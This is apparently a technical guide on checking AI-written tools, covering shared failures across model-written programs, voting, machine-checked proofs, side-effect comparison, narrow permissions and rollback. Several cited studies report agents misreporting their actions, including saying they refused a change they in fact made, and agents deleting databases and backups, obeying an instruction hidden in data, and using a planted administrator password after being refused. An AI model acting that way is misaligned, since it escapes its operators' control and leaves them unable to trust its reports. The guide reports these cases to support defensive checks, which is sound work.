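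Knight and Leveson found that their students' programs did not fail independently, and Ron and colleagues found the same for programs written by AI agents. If the agents' 48 programs had failed independently at their individual rates, at least two would have been expected to fail together on about 115 of the million inputs, but this happened on 429.

Writing the programs in different languages didn't remove the overlap in their failures. In each of the three languages, at least two programs failed together on 419 inputs. The total across all languages was only 429, so these must have been nearly the same inputs in each language.

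Voting still reduced the number of failures. The researchers simulated all 17,296 possible groups of three, counting a group as wrong whenever two or more members were wrong:

| | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures in a million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

Much of the improvement in the average comes from outvoting one bad program. The worst program contributes 218 of the average 387 failures per program, and the other 47 averaged about 173 failures each. At most 429 of its 10,469 failures coincided with another program's, so the other two members of a group nearly always outvoted it. The gain would have been far larger if the programs had failed independently. With three such programs, each with the average failure rate, the vote would fail on less than one input in a million.

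### The mistake that many programs shared

Most of the shared failures came from two of the 15 conditions, both of which ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct method finds the smallest circle that contains the points. Many of the programs instead calculated the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three points. This Python function makes the same mistake:

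```python
from math import dist

def radius_needed(a, b, c):
    """Return the radius of the smallest circle containing a, b and c."""
    x, y, z = sorted([dist(a, b), dist(b, c), dist(a, c)])
    twice_area = abs((b[0] - a[0]) * (c[1] - a[1])
                     - (b[1] - a[1]) * (c[0] - a[0]))
    return x * y * z / (2 * twice_area)
```

If no angle of the triangle is wider than 90 degrees, the circumcircle is the smallest circle that contains the triangle, so the function is right. If one angle is wider, a smaller circle with the triangle's longest side as its diameter also contains it.

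The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) form a very flat triangle. A circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) contains all three. But their circumcircle has its centre at (5, −12) and a radius of 13, so the function returns 13 instead of 5.

Even this triangle exposes the fault only if the limit on the circle's size lies between the two values. Both calculations give the same answer with a limit of 20, where the points fit, and with a limit of 4, where they don't. With a limit of 8, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle reports that they don't.

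The correction is to add two lines before the last one:

```python
    if x * x + y * y <= z * z:
        return z / 2
```

Three programs that all use the circumcircle will agree with each other, so voting or comparing them won't reveal the fault. Of the accepted programs, 21 failed on at least one input. These form 210 pairs, and in 121 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In most of those 121 pairs, the two programs came from different agents.

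A few other shared failures came from an ambiguity in the specification. Two conditions concern the angle at a point, which can be measured in two equivalent ways, and the specification left open which to use. The required comparison function treats nearly equal numbers as equal, so the two measurements could give different results for angles very close to the limit. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro used one measurement and the reference program used the other. Such a disagreement is a reason to clarify the specification before deciding which program is wrong.

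### What mixing models adds

Nogueira and colleagues also found strongly correlated failures across 224 problems, which suggests the correlation isn't peculiar to one specification. For each pair of programs, they counted how many tests both failed and compared that with the number expected by chance. If two programs each fail 6 of 30 tests, for example, they should share 6 × 6 / 30 = 1.2 failures on average. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance on ordinary inputs, and about 72% did on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

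They then measured the improvement from voting as a share of the improvement that independent versions would give. Zero means that voting did no better than the average version, and 1 means that it did as well as it would with independent versions.

| How the group was formed | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| At least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
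| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| At least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Voting among three versions achieved less than half of the possible gain, and using five hardly changed that. The average reliability score rose only from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 with three versions and 0.91 with five.

Asking the same model again is the least effective way to get a second opinion. Mixing models helped most, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. The choice of models also mattered. Combining GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three versions and 0.69 with five.

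Even the most reliable pair of models scored 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 that GPT-OSS scored alone. A weak model can outvote a strong one, so a library should first compare any voting scheme with its best single author model. Within the study, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, so the largest models of 2026, which the study left out, may share fewer mistakes.

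Programs that fail in different ways can also share a mistake. For one problem, which asked how values on a grid were connected, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them used overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, without examining how the values were arranged.

For a tool library, a second version of each tool may be most useful before approval. A different model should write it from the specification, without seeing the first. The checker can then run both versions on 30,000 realistic inputs and examine only those where they disagree, so nobody has to write 30,000 expected answers. This will find most mistakes that only one version makes, but a long run of agreement doesn't establish a failure rate below 0.01%, because both versions could share a mistake like the circumcircle one.

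### A proof that covers every input

Passing more tests lowers the bound on how much error can remain, but never to zero. A machine-checked proof can rule out a kind of error for every input the specification allows.

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Its programs contain statements about what must be true, and the verifier tries to prove them without running the code. This one finds the longest delay in a list:

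```dafny
method LongestDelay(delays: seq<int>) returns (longest: int)
  requires |delays| > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |delays| ==> delays[i] <= longest
  ensures longest in delays
{
  longest := delays[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |delays|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |delays|
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> delays[i] <= longest
    invariant longest in delays
  {
    if delays[k] > longest { longest := delays[k]; }
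    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which the caller must satisfy by passing a non-empty list. The two `ensures` lines are postconditions, which the method must satisfy when it finishes. No delay in the list may be larger than the result, and the result must be in the list.

An invariant is a statement that stays true throughout a loop. Here, the main invariant is that `longest` is at least as large as each of the first k delays. The proof has three steps:

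1. The invariant is true at the start, when k is 1 and `longest` is the first delay.
2. If it is true before a pass through the loop, it is true afterwards, because the code compares `longest` with the next delay and keeps the larger.
3. When the loop ends, k equals the length of the list, so the invariant applies to every delay.

The argument works for a list of delays of any length. The verifier also proves that the loop ends, because k rises by 1 on each pass and can't exceed the length of the list.

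Dafny turns a program and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. Rice's theorem applies here too, so the solver sometimes fails to prove that a correct program meets its specification. A rejection may mean the code is wrong, an invariant is missing, or the problem is too hard for the solver.

Finding a proof can take many attempts, but checking a finished one is mechanical. George Necula and Peter Lee used this difference in the 1990s to develop proof-carrying code. The supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys the user's rules, and the user's computer checks the proof before running the program. A tool library can use the same method even if the author model is unreliable or dishonest, as long as the library controls the specification and runs a trustworthy checker.

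The library must also stop the author model from weakening the specification or skipping the proof. Dafny has commands that make the verifier accept a statement without proving it. The system described in *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) rejects files containing these commands and checks that every original precondition and postcondition is still there. Another model then looks for subtler tricks, such as redefining a condition so that it is always true.

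### What the proof leaves out

A proof shows only that the code meets its specification. Without the last `ensures` line in `LongestDelay`, a version that added 1 to the right answer would also pass, because its result would still be at least as large as every delay.

Weak specifications are common when a model writes both the specification and the code. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a 2025 system by Yue Li, Georg Zetzsche and Siva Somayyajula. The system writes programs in Dafny and then translates them into Python. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. The verifier had proved basic properties of these programs, such as that the code would finish, but nothing about whether the answer was right.

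The original system's prompt encouraged this. Its example had no postcondition and listed expected results as runtime checks. Requiring postconditions would presumably help, but it wouldn't guarantee good ones. Vempaty and colleagues built a system that requires every part of a program to have a postcondition linked to a separate specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause, although faults in the translation to Rust or in the tests could explain some failures.

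One way to test a specification is to turn its postcondition into a small program and check that it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Of 1,316 programs that had passed both the verifier and the hidden tests, only 535 also passed a set of checks that included this one.

A proof covers only inputs that meet the tool's preconditions. The proof for `LongestDelay` doesn't apply to an empty list, but a calling model could still send one because its request doesn't go through Dafny's verifier. The software around the tool therefore has to check each precondition when the call arrives and return a clear error if the input breaks it.

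De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes how Claude rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean, a language for programs and mathematical proofs. Claude proved that compressing any data under 1 GiB and then decompressing it returns the original. This is a strong result, but it doesn't show that the output is a valid zlib file, because two functions that left the data unchanged would satisfy the same property. The project also used the library's existing tests to check this. The proof also depends on software outside the program.

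In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes had Claude attack this software with 105 million test runs. The runs revealed no memory errors in the verified code, but they did reveal a crash in the part that reads archives, which nobody had verified. A 156-byte archive could give a file's size as several exabytes, and the program would try to reserve that much memory. The runs also exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that all compiled Lean programs use.

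Compilers can have faults as well. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text function in Lean whose compiled code returned a different result from its mathematical definition. The company used this contradiction to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. Lean's developers have since fixed the fault, which affected only proofs that relied on running compiled code. Lean can list that reliance among a proof's assumptions, so a library can reject such proofs.

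### What models can prove in 2026

Models can now prove many small programs correct when someone supplies a good specification. Breen and colleagues translated 250 competition problems into Dafny and gave their system up to 20 attempts at each. The system made repairs using the verifier's error messages, and it wrote and proved programs for 56.4% of the problems, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. The system succeeded on 75% of easy problems, 52% of medium ones and 28% of hard ones.

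The researchers then translated the 127 proved programs for easy and medium problems into Python and ran the competition's own tests. Only 38 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, but none gave a wrong answer. The specifications didn't limit running time, so the system could choose a slow method that was easy to prove. Dafny's translation into Python also adds some delay. A tool library would need to test speed separately.

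Good instructions help even recent models verify programs. *VeriSkill* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol on C programs. With Frama-C, a verifier for C, the agents succeeded on about 57% of the tasks without a skill, and on 75% and 83% with a skill, a set of instructions refined from earlier failures. When the agents had to translate the programs into Dafny, the skill raised success from 14% and 17% to 57% and 66%. A program counted as a success if the verifier accepted it and the agent hadn't changed the program's behavior, so some successes may have had weak specifications.

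With more time and some human guidance, models can verify much harder programs. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) used Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to verify 37 algorithms, mostly for analysing networks. Dijkstra's method for finding shortest routes took 456 lines of Dafny and was finished within about a day. The largest, which tests whether a network stays connected after losing any two points, took 9,731 lines and two weeks.

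People reviewed and approved each specification before the proof began. Software then locked the specification and every definition it used, because changing a definition can weaken a specification without altering its text. Before attempting a proof, the system tested the specification and the proposed invariants on random inputs, which exposed many false statements.

These results make proof practical for tools that do self-contained work, such as sorting records, merging time slots or calculating charges. Proof is especially attractive when the specification is much simpler than the code. De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification, and proving that the fast program always gives the same answer. For the meeting function, the slow program could try every starting time in order from the earliest and return the first that works.

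Many everyday tools are harder to prove correct because they call Python packages, websites or databases that have no formal specification. A proof also wouldn't reveal that `count_late` was receiving minutes instead of hours.

Often the best option is to prove one important part and test the rest. In `unpack_archive`, for example, a small function could turn each name from the archive into a destination path, and a proof could show that the path is always inside the chosen folder. But the proof would assume that a file written to that path ends up in that folder. If the folder contains a symbolic link, a shortcut that the operating system follows automatically, the file can still end up somewhere else.

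## Checking what the script changes besides its output

A *side effect* is anything a run does besides returning a value, such as changing files or databases or sending messages. Overwriting notes, as with `unpack_archive`, is one example. A tool that counts late deliveries correctly will pass every check of its output even if it also deletes the delivery records, emails every customer or copies a password.

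Models that run code often miss such damage too. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, including 207 cases of confirmed harm or a working attack. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People mostly publish striking failures, so these figures don't show how often agents do damage, but they are a good reason not to rely on an agent's own account of what it changed.

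### Comparing the state before and after

A checker can find most side effects by comparing the tool's surroundings before and after a trial run:

1. List in the specification everything the tool may change.
2. Record the state of everything the tool can reach.
3. Run the tool.
4. Record the state again.
5. Compare the two records, and treat every unlisted difference as a failure.

The last rule is strict because nobody can list every harmful change in advance, while the permitted changes usually fit in a few lines. For example, `unpack_archive` may create new files inside the chosen folder, but it may not alter or delete existing files, use the network or leave a program running.

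For files, two short functions are enough:

```python
import hashlib
from pathlib import Path

def record_state(root):
    """Describe everything under root."""
    state = {}
    for path in Path(root).rglob("*"):
        if path.is_symlink():
            state[path] = f"link to {path.readlink()}"
        elif path.is_file():
            state[path] = hashlib.sha256(path.read_bytes()).hexdigest()
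        else:
            state[path] = "folder or special file"
    return state

def compare(before, after):
    """Return the paths that the run added, deleted and changed."""
    added = after.keys() - before.keys()
    deleted = before.keys() - after.keys()
    changed = {p for p in before.keys() & after.keys()
               if before[p] != after[p]}
    return added, deleted, changed
```

SHA-256 turns a file's contents into a short fingerprint, and in practice files with different contents never have the same one. File sizes and dates are less reliable, because a tool can replace a file with another of the same size and reset its date. A fuller version of this code would also record each file's owner and permissions. The checker should run the code outside the sandbox, where the tool can't alter the records.

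The comparison must cover more than the folder the tool is meant to use. In 42% of the cases that Zhong and colleagues analysed, the harm reached system files, personal files or secrets outside the project. In the Docker setup described earlier, the container's own files are read-only, so recording `/work` covers every file that survives the run.

### The archive function on two archives

Suppose `/work` contains a file called `notes.txt` and an empty folder called `out`. The checker first runs `unpack_archive` on an ordinary archive containing `report.txt` and `march.csv`, with `out` as the destination. It then restores the original state and runs `unpack_archive` with the same destination on a hostile archive containing `report.txt` and `../notes.txt`.

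| | Before | After the ordinary archive | After the hostile archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/work/notes.txt` | Present | Unchanged | **Changed** |
| `/work/out/report.txt` | Absent | Added | Added |
| `/work/out/march.csv` | Absent | Added | Absent |
| Returned value | | 2 | 2 |

The function joins the folder and the second name into `/work/out/../notes.txt`, and the operating system treats `..` as the folder above. Only the changed fingerprint of `notes.txt` shows the fault. If `/work` had contained no `notes.txt`, the comparison would have listed a new file outside `out`, which is also a failure.

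The remedy is to check every name before writing anything. These lines go just before the existing loop:

```python
        root = os.path.realpath(folder)
        for name in archive.namelist():
            target = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(root, name))
            if os.path.commonpath([root, target]) != root:
                raise ValueError(f"{name} would land outside {folder}")
```

`realpath` works out where a path leads, including through symbolic links. With this change, the hostile archive should cause an error and leave `/work` as it was, and the checker should confirm both.

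### The same script on two versions of Python

The attack also works on tar archives, another common format, but there the result can depend on the version of Python. This tool leaves the unpacking to Python's own `extractall`:

```python
import tarfile

def unpack_tar(archive_path, folder):
    """Unpack a tar archive into folder. Return the number of files."""
    with tarfile.open(archive_path) as archive:
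        archive.extractall(folder)
        return sum(member.isfile() for member in archive.getmembers())
```

With a standard copy of Python 3.13, calling `extractall` on a tar archive containing `../notes.txt` overwrites `notes.txt` in the parent directory and returns normally. With Python 3.14, `extractall` refuses the file and raises `OutsideDestinationError`.

According to the documentation for Python's *tarfile* module, `extractall` has passed each item in an archive through a filter since Python 3.12. Until Python 3.14, the default was equivalent to the `fully_trusted` filter, which accepts everything. The default is now `data`, which rejects paths and links that lead outside the destination folder.

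*PEP 706* (Viktorin, 2023), which proposed this change, argues that dangerous operations should look dangerous, but that `extractall` "looks benign in a code review". Python 3.12 and 3.13 issue a warning if the script names no filter, but they still extract the archive without filtering it. By default, Python hides this kind of warning when it comes from imported code, which includes most library tools.

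The default filter depends on the build of Python as well as its version. Red Hat, which distributes its own builds, makes `data` the default in older versions too. Its bug report *python3.12 defaults to fully trusted tarfile data filter* records that its Python 3.12 package at first lacked this setting, so two builds of the same version could treat the same archive differently.

The newer default isn't completely safe either. OSV's *PSF-2025-9* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw that let an archive write outside the folder despite the `data` filter, including in scripts that relied on the new default in 3.14. According to Python's documentation, no filter blocks every danger, and the built-in ones don't stop an archive from filling the disk.

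The tool should therefore specify the filter explicitly, with `extractall(folder, filter="data")`. A version of Python too old to have filters will then stop with an error instead of unpacking the archive unsafely. The test set for every machine where the tool will run should also include the hostile archive, because passing on one build of Python is weak evidence that the tool will pass on another.

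### Databases, services and processes

File fingerprints miss changes elsewhere, so the checker needs a suitable record for each kind of thing the tool can reach:

| What to check | What to record | An unlisted difference |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | Every row of every table | A discount on all orders instead of one |
| Network requests | Every request, logged by a stand-in for the service | A second copy of an email |
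| Processes | Programs running before and after the call | A helper program that never stops |
| Settings | Accounts, permissions, scheduled jobs and environment variables | A new administrator account |
| Secrets | Which files the tool opened, or any use of decoy passwords | A read of a key that the job doesn't need |

Detecting network requests and access to secrets requires a log made while the script runs. Sending an email leaves no record on the sender's machine unless the software saves a copy, and reading a password changes nothing.

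*Agent-Diff* (2026) matches database rows from before and after a run by primary key, the value that identifies each row. Rows whose keys appear only afterwards were inserted, rows whose keys appear only beforehand were deleted, and matching rows with different contents were updated. Some databases can do much of this themselves. *Git4Data* (2026) describes one in which a single command lists the differences between two snapshots of a table.

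In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) applied the strict rule to AI agents working in simulated business software. Each run started with a fresh database, and a program compared the final contents with the original. It ignored columns such as timestamps, which differ in every run, and checked the other changes against what the task allowed. In some runs, models from one family made a change that needed prior approval but said they had refused to make it, so someone reading the transcript would have marked those runs as safe.

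When the correct final state is known exactly, the checker can instead compare it with the state the script leaves behind. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) does this for 507 business cases, so it catches duplicate records and changes to unrelated records as well as missing changes.

Comparing logs of changes can cause false alarms. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) notes that two logs can differ even when the final rows agree, for instance because the same updates happened in a different order. The study therefore sorts the rows before taking their fingerprints.

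A final comparison can also miss changes that a log would catch. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that two writes can cancel out and leave no net difference. If a tool sets every price to zero and restores the prices a minute later, the two snapshots match, but customers may have ordered goods for free in between. A tool that changes shared data therefore needs both a comparison and a log.

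### Repeats, interruptions and bad inputs

One run on good input tests only the easiest case. Four more trials, each with the same comparison, cover situations that are common once a tool is in use.

A script may run twice, because the calling model may repeat a call that worked if the reply gets lost. Unpacking an archive twice leaves the same files as unpacking it once, but if someone edited `report.txt` between the runs, the second run overwrites the edits. A tool that sends invoices may send the same invoice twice.

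*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends attaching an idempotency key, a label that is the same for every attempt at one action. A service that supports such keys carries out the action at most once. The paper's key combines the agent, the kind of action, its details and a time period, so two intentional, identical payments within one period would also count as one. If the service doesn't support keys, the software can check whether the first attempt succeeded before retrying, but two simultaneous retries can still both go through.

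**Stopping halfway.** The checker stops the tool at several points and looks at what the tool has left behind. When stopped partway, `unpack_archive` leaves only some of the files, and one of them may be incomplete. `extractall` can also leave an archive half unpacked when it stops with an error. A safer tool would unpack into a new temporary folder and rename that folder once every file is complete. A database transaction applies a group of changes together or not at all, but in some databases this doesn't cover changes to a table's structure.

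A call that fails on invalid input should normally change nothing, but `unpack_archive` can erase a file when the archive contains damaged data. It opens the destination for writing, which empties any existing file of that name, before it tries to read the damaged data. The calling model gets an error message, and the user loses a good copy of the file. Reading the data before opening the destination would prevent this.

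**Two runs at once.** If two archives both contain `report.txt` and two calls unpack them into the same folder, one report overwrites the other, though both calls return the right count. A test of simultaneous calls needs many repetitions because the result can depend on which call reaches a particular line first. A clean result is fairly weak evidence that simultaneous calls are safe, and it is often simpler to allow only one call at a time.

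A tool that uses a model, random numbers or the clock needs repeated runs in the other trials as well. Khurdi found 13 combinations of model and task that sometimes caused damage, and a single run of one of these caused no damage 80% of the time. The figure was 57.5% for combinations from other models, but there were only five of these, too few to confirm the first result. An ordinary script varies much less between runs than an agent that chooses its actions each time, so testing it with different inputs usually reveals more than repeating the same run.

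### How two systems test generated tools

Two systems described in 2026 include checks of this kind. In *CrossEnv*, Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write tools for simulated services, which they used to train other models. When a tool only reads data, their tests check that its answer is right and the data is unchanged. When it creates, updates or deletes something, they check that the intended change happened and confirm it with a later query. They also try invalid inputs and conflicting operations. The coding agent repairs any tool that fails, and the tests are run again.

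Yu and colleagues don't report how many tools failed these tests or how many faults got through. They sampled 100 finished training tasks, and the reference solution worked in all of them. But a task entered the collection only after its reference solution had worked, so the perfect score mainly shows that the solutions could be repeated.

*ToolSmith* (Vakudavathu, Mukherjee et al., 2026) describes a system from IBM Research that writes tools for companies' internal services. It tests them with plain-language requests containing real values from the service, such as existing user numbers. After running a tool meant to change something, the system works out what the new state should be and queries the service to see whether it matches. The paper reports no results and leaves benchmarking to future work.

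ToolSmith skips the state check for tools meant only to fetch data, where an unexpected change is easiest to overlook. A tool that fetches unread messages might also mark them as read. CrossEnv's rule that reading must leave the data unchanged would catch this if the data includes each message's read status.

A follow-up query can also miss unintended changes. If a tool should cancel order 42, a query can confirm that it did, but only comparing all the orders before and after the run shows whether it also cancelled order 43.

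### Narrow permissions

No set of trials covers every input, so the tool should also run with as little access as possible. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) measured how much this helps. It tested six small open-weight models on nine database systems with the default access, and on eight of those systems with a restricted account as well. The restricted accounts mostly followed the suppliers' advice. They couldn't delete whole tables, but nearly all could delete individual rows, because applications need to do that.

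In an analysis added after the first results, the restricted accounts eliminated the loss of original rows on two systems, Valkey and Kafka. They made almost no difference on four others, including PostgreSQL and MySQL. On those four, between a third and a little over half of the loss came from deletions prompted by an instruction the researchers had hidden in the data. The accounts had permission to delete rows, and the database had no way to distinguish wanted deletions from unwanted ones.

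A tool library can restrict access further than this, because each tool does only one job. A tool that counts late deliveries only needs to read one table, and if that is all its permissions allow, a fault in its code can't delete anything. Permissions are less useful for a tool that deletes old records, because the access it needs also lets it delete the wrong ones.

Restrictions can also fail if the agent can read the password to an account with more privileges. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in an application table. In 24 of 4,032 trials with restricted accounts, agents read the password and used it, mostly after the database had refused a request.

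### Rollback

A snapshot taken before each call can be used to undo damage that the permissions allowed. Kaya and colleagues tested recovery by running 22 kinds of mistake from a script, without a model, on four database systems. The suppliers' minimum backup setup restored every protected row. But on MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes remained after the restoration, because the backup covered only the application's data.

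Backups also need to be stored where the tool can't access them. Kaya and colleagues report that a coding agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted the production database and its automatic snapshots in February 2026. In April, an agent at PocketOS deleted a storage volume that held both the database and its backups. Both organisations got their data back only because their providers had other copies.

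*Planarian* (2026) reports that full snapshots after each tool call added 20% to the running time on one set of tasks and 59% on another, while its lighter method added about 1% and less than 3%. With the lighter method, a snapshot before every call is a reasonable default.

The rollback has to restore everything together. *DeltaBox* (2026) warns that restoring only the files leaves running programs with outdated contents in memory. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that deleting messages from an agent's conversation reverses neither a file change nor a request already sent. It also reports that in 25 of 63 cases, calculations cached on the model's server from abandoned work changed a later decision, until the server rebuilt its cache.

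Rollback can't reverse a sent message or a payment, because the result is in someone else's system. Restoring the sender's database doesn't remove an email from the recipient's inbox, and the recipient may already have acted on it. A refund is a new payment that the other side may have to agree to. Restoring the database can also erase the record that the tool sent the email, so the tool may send it again.

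*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found that few systems have any form of rollback and even fewer have methods for handling outside effects. The practical alternative is to delay those effects. A tool can queue emails and payments for separate software to release after the checks pass. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites work in which holding back outside actions for validation reduced irreversible mistakes.

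### Previews and approval

Many tools offer a preview, also called a dry run, which lists what the tool would do without doing it. If the author model writes the preview, it is one more piece of unchecked code. This one is meant to accompany `unpack_archive`:

```python
def preview(archive_path, folder):
    """List the files that unpack_archive would write."""
    with zipfile.ZipFile(archive_path) as archive:
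        return [os.path.join(folder, os.path.basename(name))
                for name in archive.namelist()
                if not name.endswith("/")]
```

`basename` keeps only the last part of each name. For the hostile archive, the preview therefore lists `/work/out/report.txt` and `/work/out/notes.txt`, both inside the folder, and a person would have no reason to object. The real function then overwrites `/work/notes.txt`. To test a preview, the checker should confirm that the preview changes nothing, then run the tool on a copy and compare the real changes with the predicted ones.

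An accurate preview is sometimes impossible. Python's tar filters examine each item just before unpacking it, because an earlier item may have created a link that changes where a later one is written. Viktorin acknowledged that this rules out a precise dry run. A preview can also be out of date by the real run if the data has changed.

It is safer to run the real tool and inspect its changes before applying them. YoloFS, a filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built for AI agents, keeps every change in a separate area until the user accepts it. After each command, it lists the files that the command created, altered or deleted. YoloFS can also ask the user before an agent reads a file that may contain secrets, since a read can't be undone.

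The test of YoloFS used 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a formatting program that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, the agent Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the remaining 3, it took the changes for normal behaviour, including the deletion of a source folder after a script had copied it. The user could still reject those changes, but only by noticing the agent's mistake. Checking the changes against a written list of permitted ones would have flagged the deleted folder automatically.

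Human approval has the same weakness when people have too many actions to approve or too little information about them. In 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed, automatic approval of actions was a contributing cause. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, often because it showed a command but not its effects. A person who approves `python3 setup.py` can't tell from that line which files the script will delete.

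Requests for approval should therefore be rare and show the actual changes. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS interrupted the user an average of 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, with almost the same success rate. For a payment tool, the software that holds the queue can show the recipient and amount from the queued payment itself rather than from the tool's description of it.

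## Approving a tool for another model and keeping it approved

A sound tool can still go wrong when another model uses it. The calling model usually sees a short entry like this one, and has to decide from it whether the tool fits the job and what to pass to it:

```text
count_late(delays: list[float]) -> int
Count the deliveries that were more than a day late.
```

The entry still gives no unit, so a calling model with a column of minutes has no reason to convert them to hours. A fuller entry leaves less to guess:

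```text
count_late(delays_in_hours: list[float]) -> int
Count the deliveries that were more than 24 hours late.
Accepts: delays in hours. An early delivery is a negative number.
Changes: nothing.
Tested on: 2,000 deliveries from the Leeds warehouse, 2026.
```

Without the last line, a calling model can't know the limits of the evidence for the tool. The author model should write most of this before the code. In *SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a model first specifies each tool's inputs, the conditions that must hold before and after a call, and its side effects, then writes the function to fit.

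### A tool made for one job and used for another

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Shao and colleagues let agents make a tool for a harmless task and then reuse it in a task where security mattered. Each of the 25 task pairs was based on a different type of security weakness.

For each unsafe result, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the stored tool was flawed or the agent had used a sound tool unsafely:

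| Model | Flawed tool | Sound tool, unsafe use | Unsafe in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48% | 28% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | 40% | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 32% | 36% | 68% |
| Qwen3-235B | 48% | 20% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28% | 40% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% | 28% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 24% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 32% | 56% |
| Average | 34.5% | 31.0% | 65.5% |

Of the 200 combinations of model and task pair, 131 were unsafe, and 62 of those involved a sound tool. A library that rejected every flawed tool would therefore still have had unsafe results in nearly a third of the combinations.

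Every pair contained a security risk, so the 65.5% does not estimate how often ordinary reuse goes wrong. The sample is also too small to rank the models, because each pair counts for 4 percentage points and only five pairs separate the best model from the worst. The best model was also the judge. All eight models are now old. The same model made and reused each tool. A different calling model would know less about how the tool was made, although a stronger one might notice more of the risks.

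The researchers also wrote five more realistic cases by hand. In one, an agent made a tool to find personal details in customer data, using a fixed list that included names and phone numbers. The agent later used the tool on medical records. The tool left in details such as age and postal code, which can be enough to identify a patient.

It would have helped if the tool had stopped at any column its list didn't cover, so that someone had to decide whether to remove "age" before the records went anywhere. More tests on customer data would not have exposed this problem.

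Shao and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, scanning each new tool before storing it and then having a second model check that the tool is safe in each new setting. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up whose team included some of the same researchers, assessed newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It reports that models still reuse tools unsafely and that safety reminders in the prompt give only superficial protection. A warning in a tool's entry is therefore a poor substitute for software that blocks unsuitable calls.

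### Whether tools help models that didn't write them

Tools do seem to help other models on average. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o study records of successful tasks and turn the recurring steps into Python functions. They tested each function on tasks it had not come from and discarded those that kept failing. Six models then used the remaining functions without any changes, on 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation and 406 tasks on realistic websites:

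| Model | Household, no tools | Household, with tools | Web, no tools | Web, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.2% | 91.0% | 10.1% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.5% | 98.5% | 21.2% | 23.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.6% | 94.8% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 99.3% | 23.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.8% | 98.5% | 32.5% | 33.7% |
| GPT-5 chat | 91.0% | 98.5% | 32.5% | 37.0% |

No model's success rate fell, and with the tools the small Qwen3.5-9B did better on household tasks than GPT-4o did without them. The programs that Ni and colleagues passed from Opus 4.8 to three open-weight models had a similar effect. The tools helped less on websites, which are less predictable, and 21.5% of GPT-4o's tool calls there ended in an error, compared with none in the household simulation, although all the functions had passed the same kind of test.

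Two other studies concern written guidance, not code. *SkillCommit* (He and Yang, 2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B advice that other models had written after failed attempts. Advice from Qwen3.6-35B raised the 9B model's accuracy by an average of 26.28 percentage points on four tasks, and advice from GPT-5.4 raised it by 20.78. GPT-5.4 is the more capable of the two advising models, so the most capable model doesn't always write the most useful advice for a particular model.

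In *SkillMentor*, Bao, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find another model's recurring mistakes and write advice to correct them. They then tried the advice made for each of eight models on the other seven. The advice always helped, but advice made for a stronger model was less useful to a weaker one. On simulated app tasks, Qwen3.5-4B scored 24.4% without advice, 31.3% with advice made for the larger Qwen3.5-9B and 35.1% with its own. The 9B model did as well with advice made for the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.6B as with its own.

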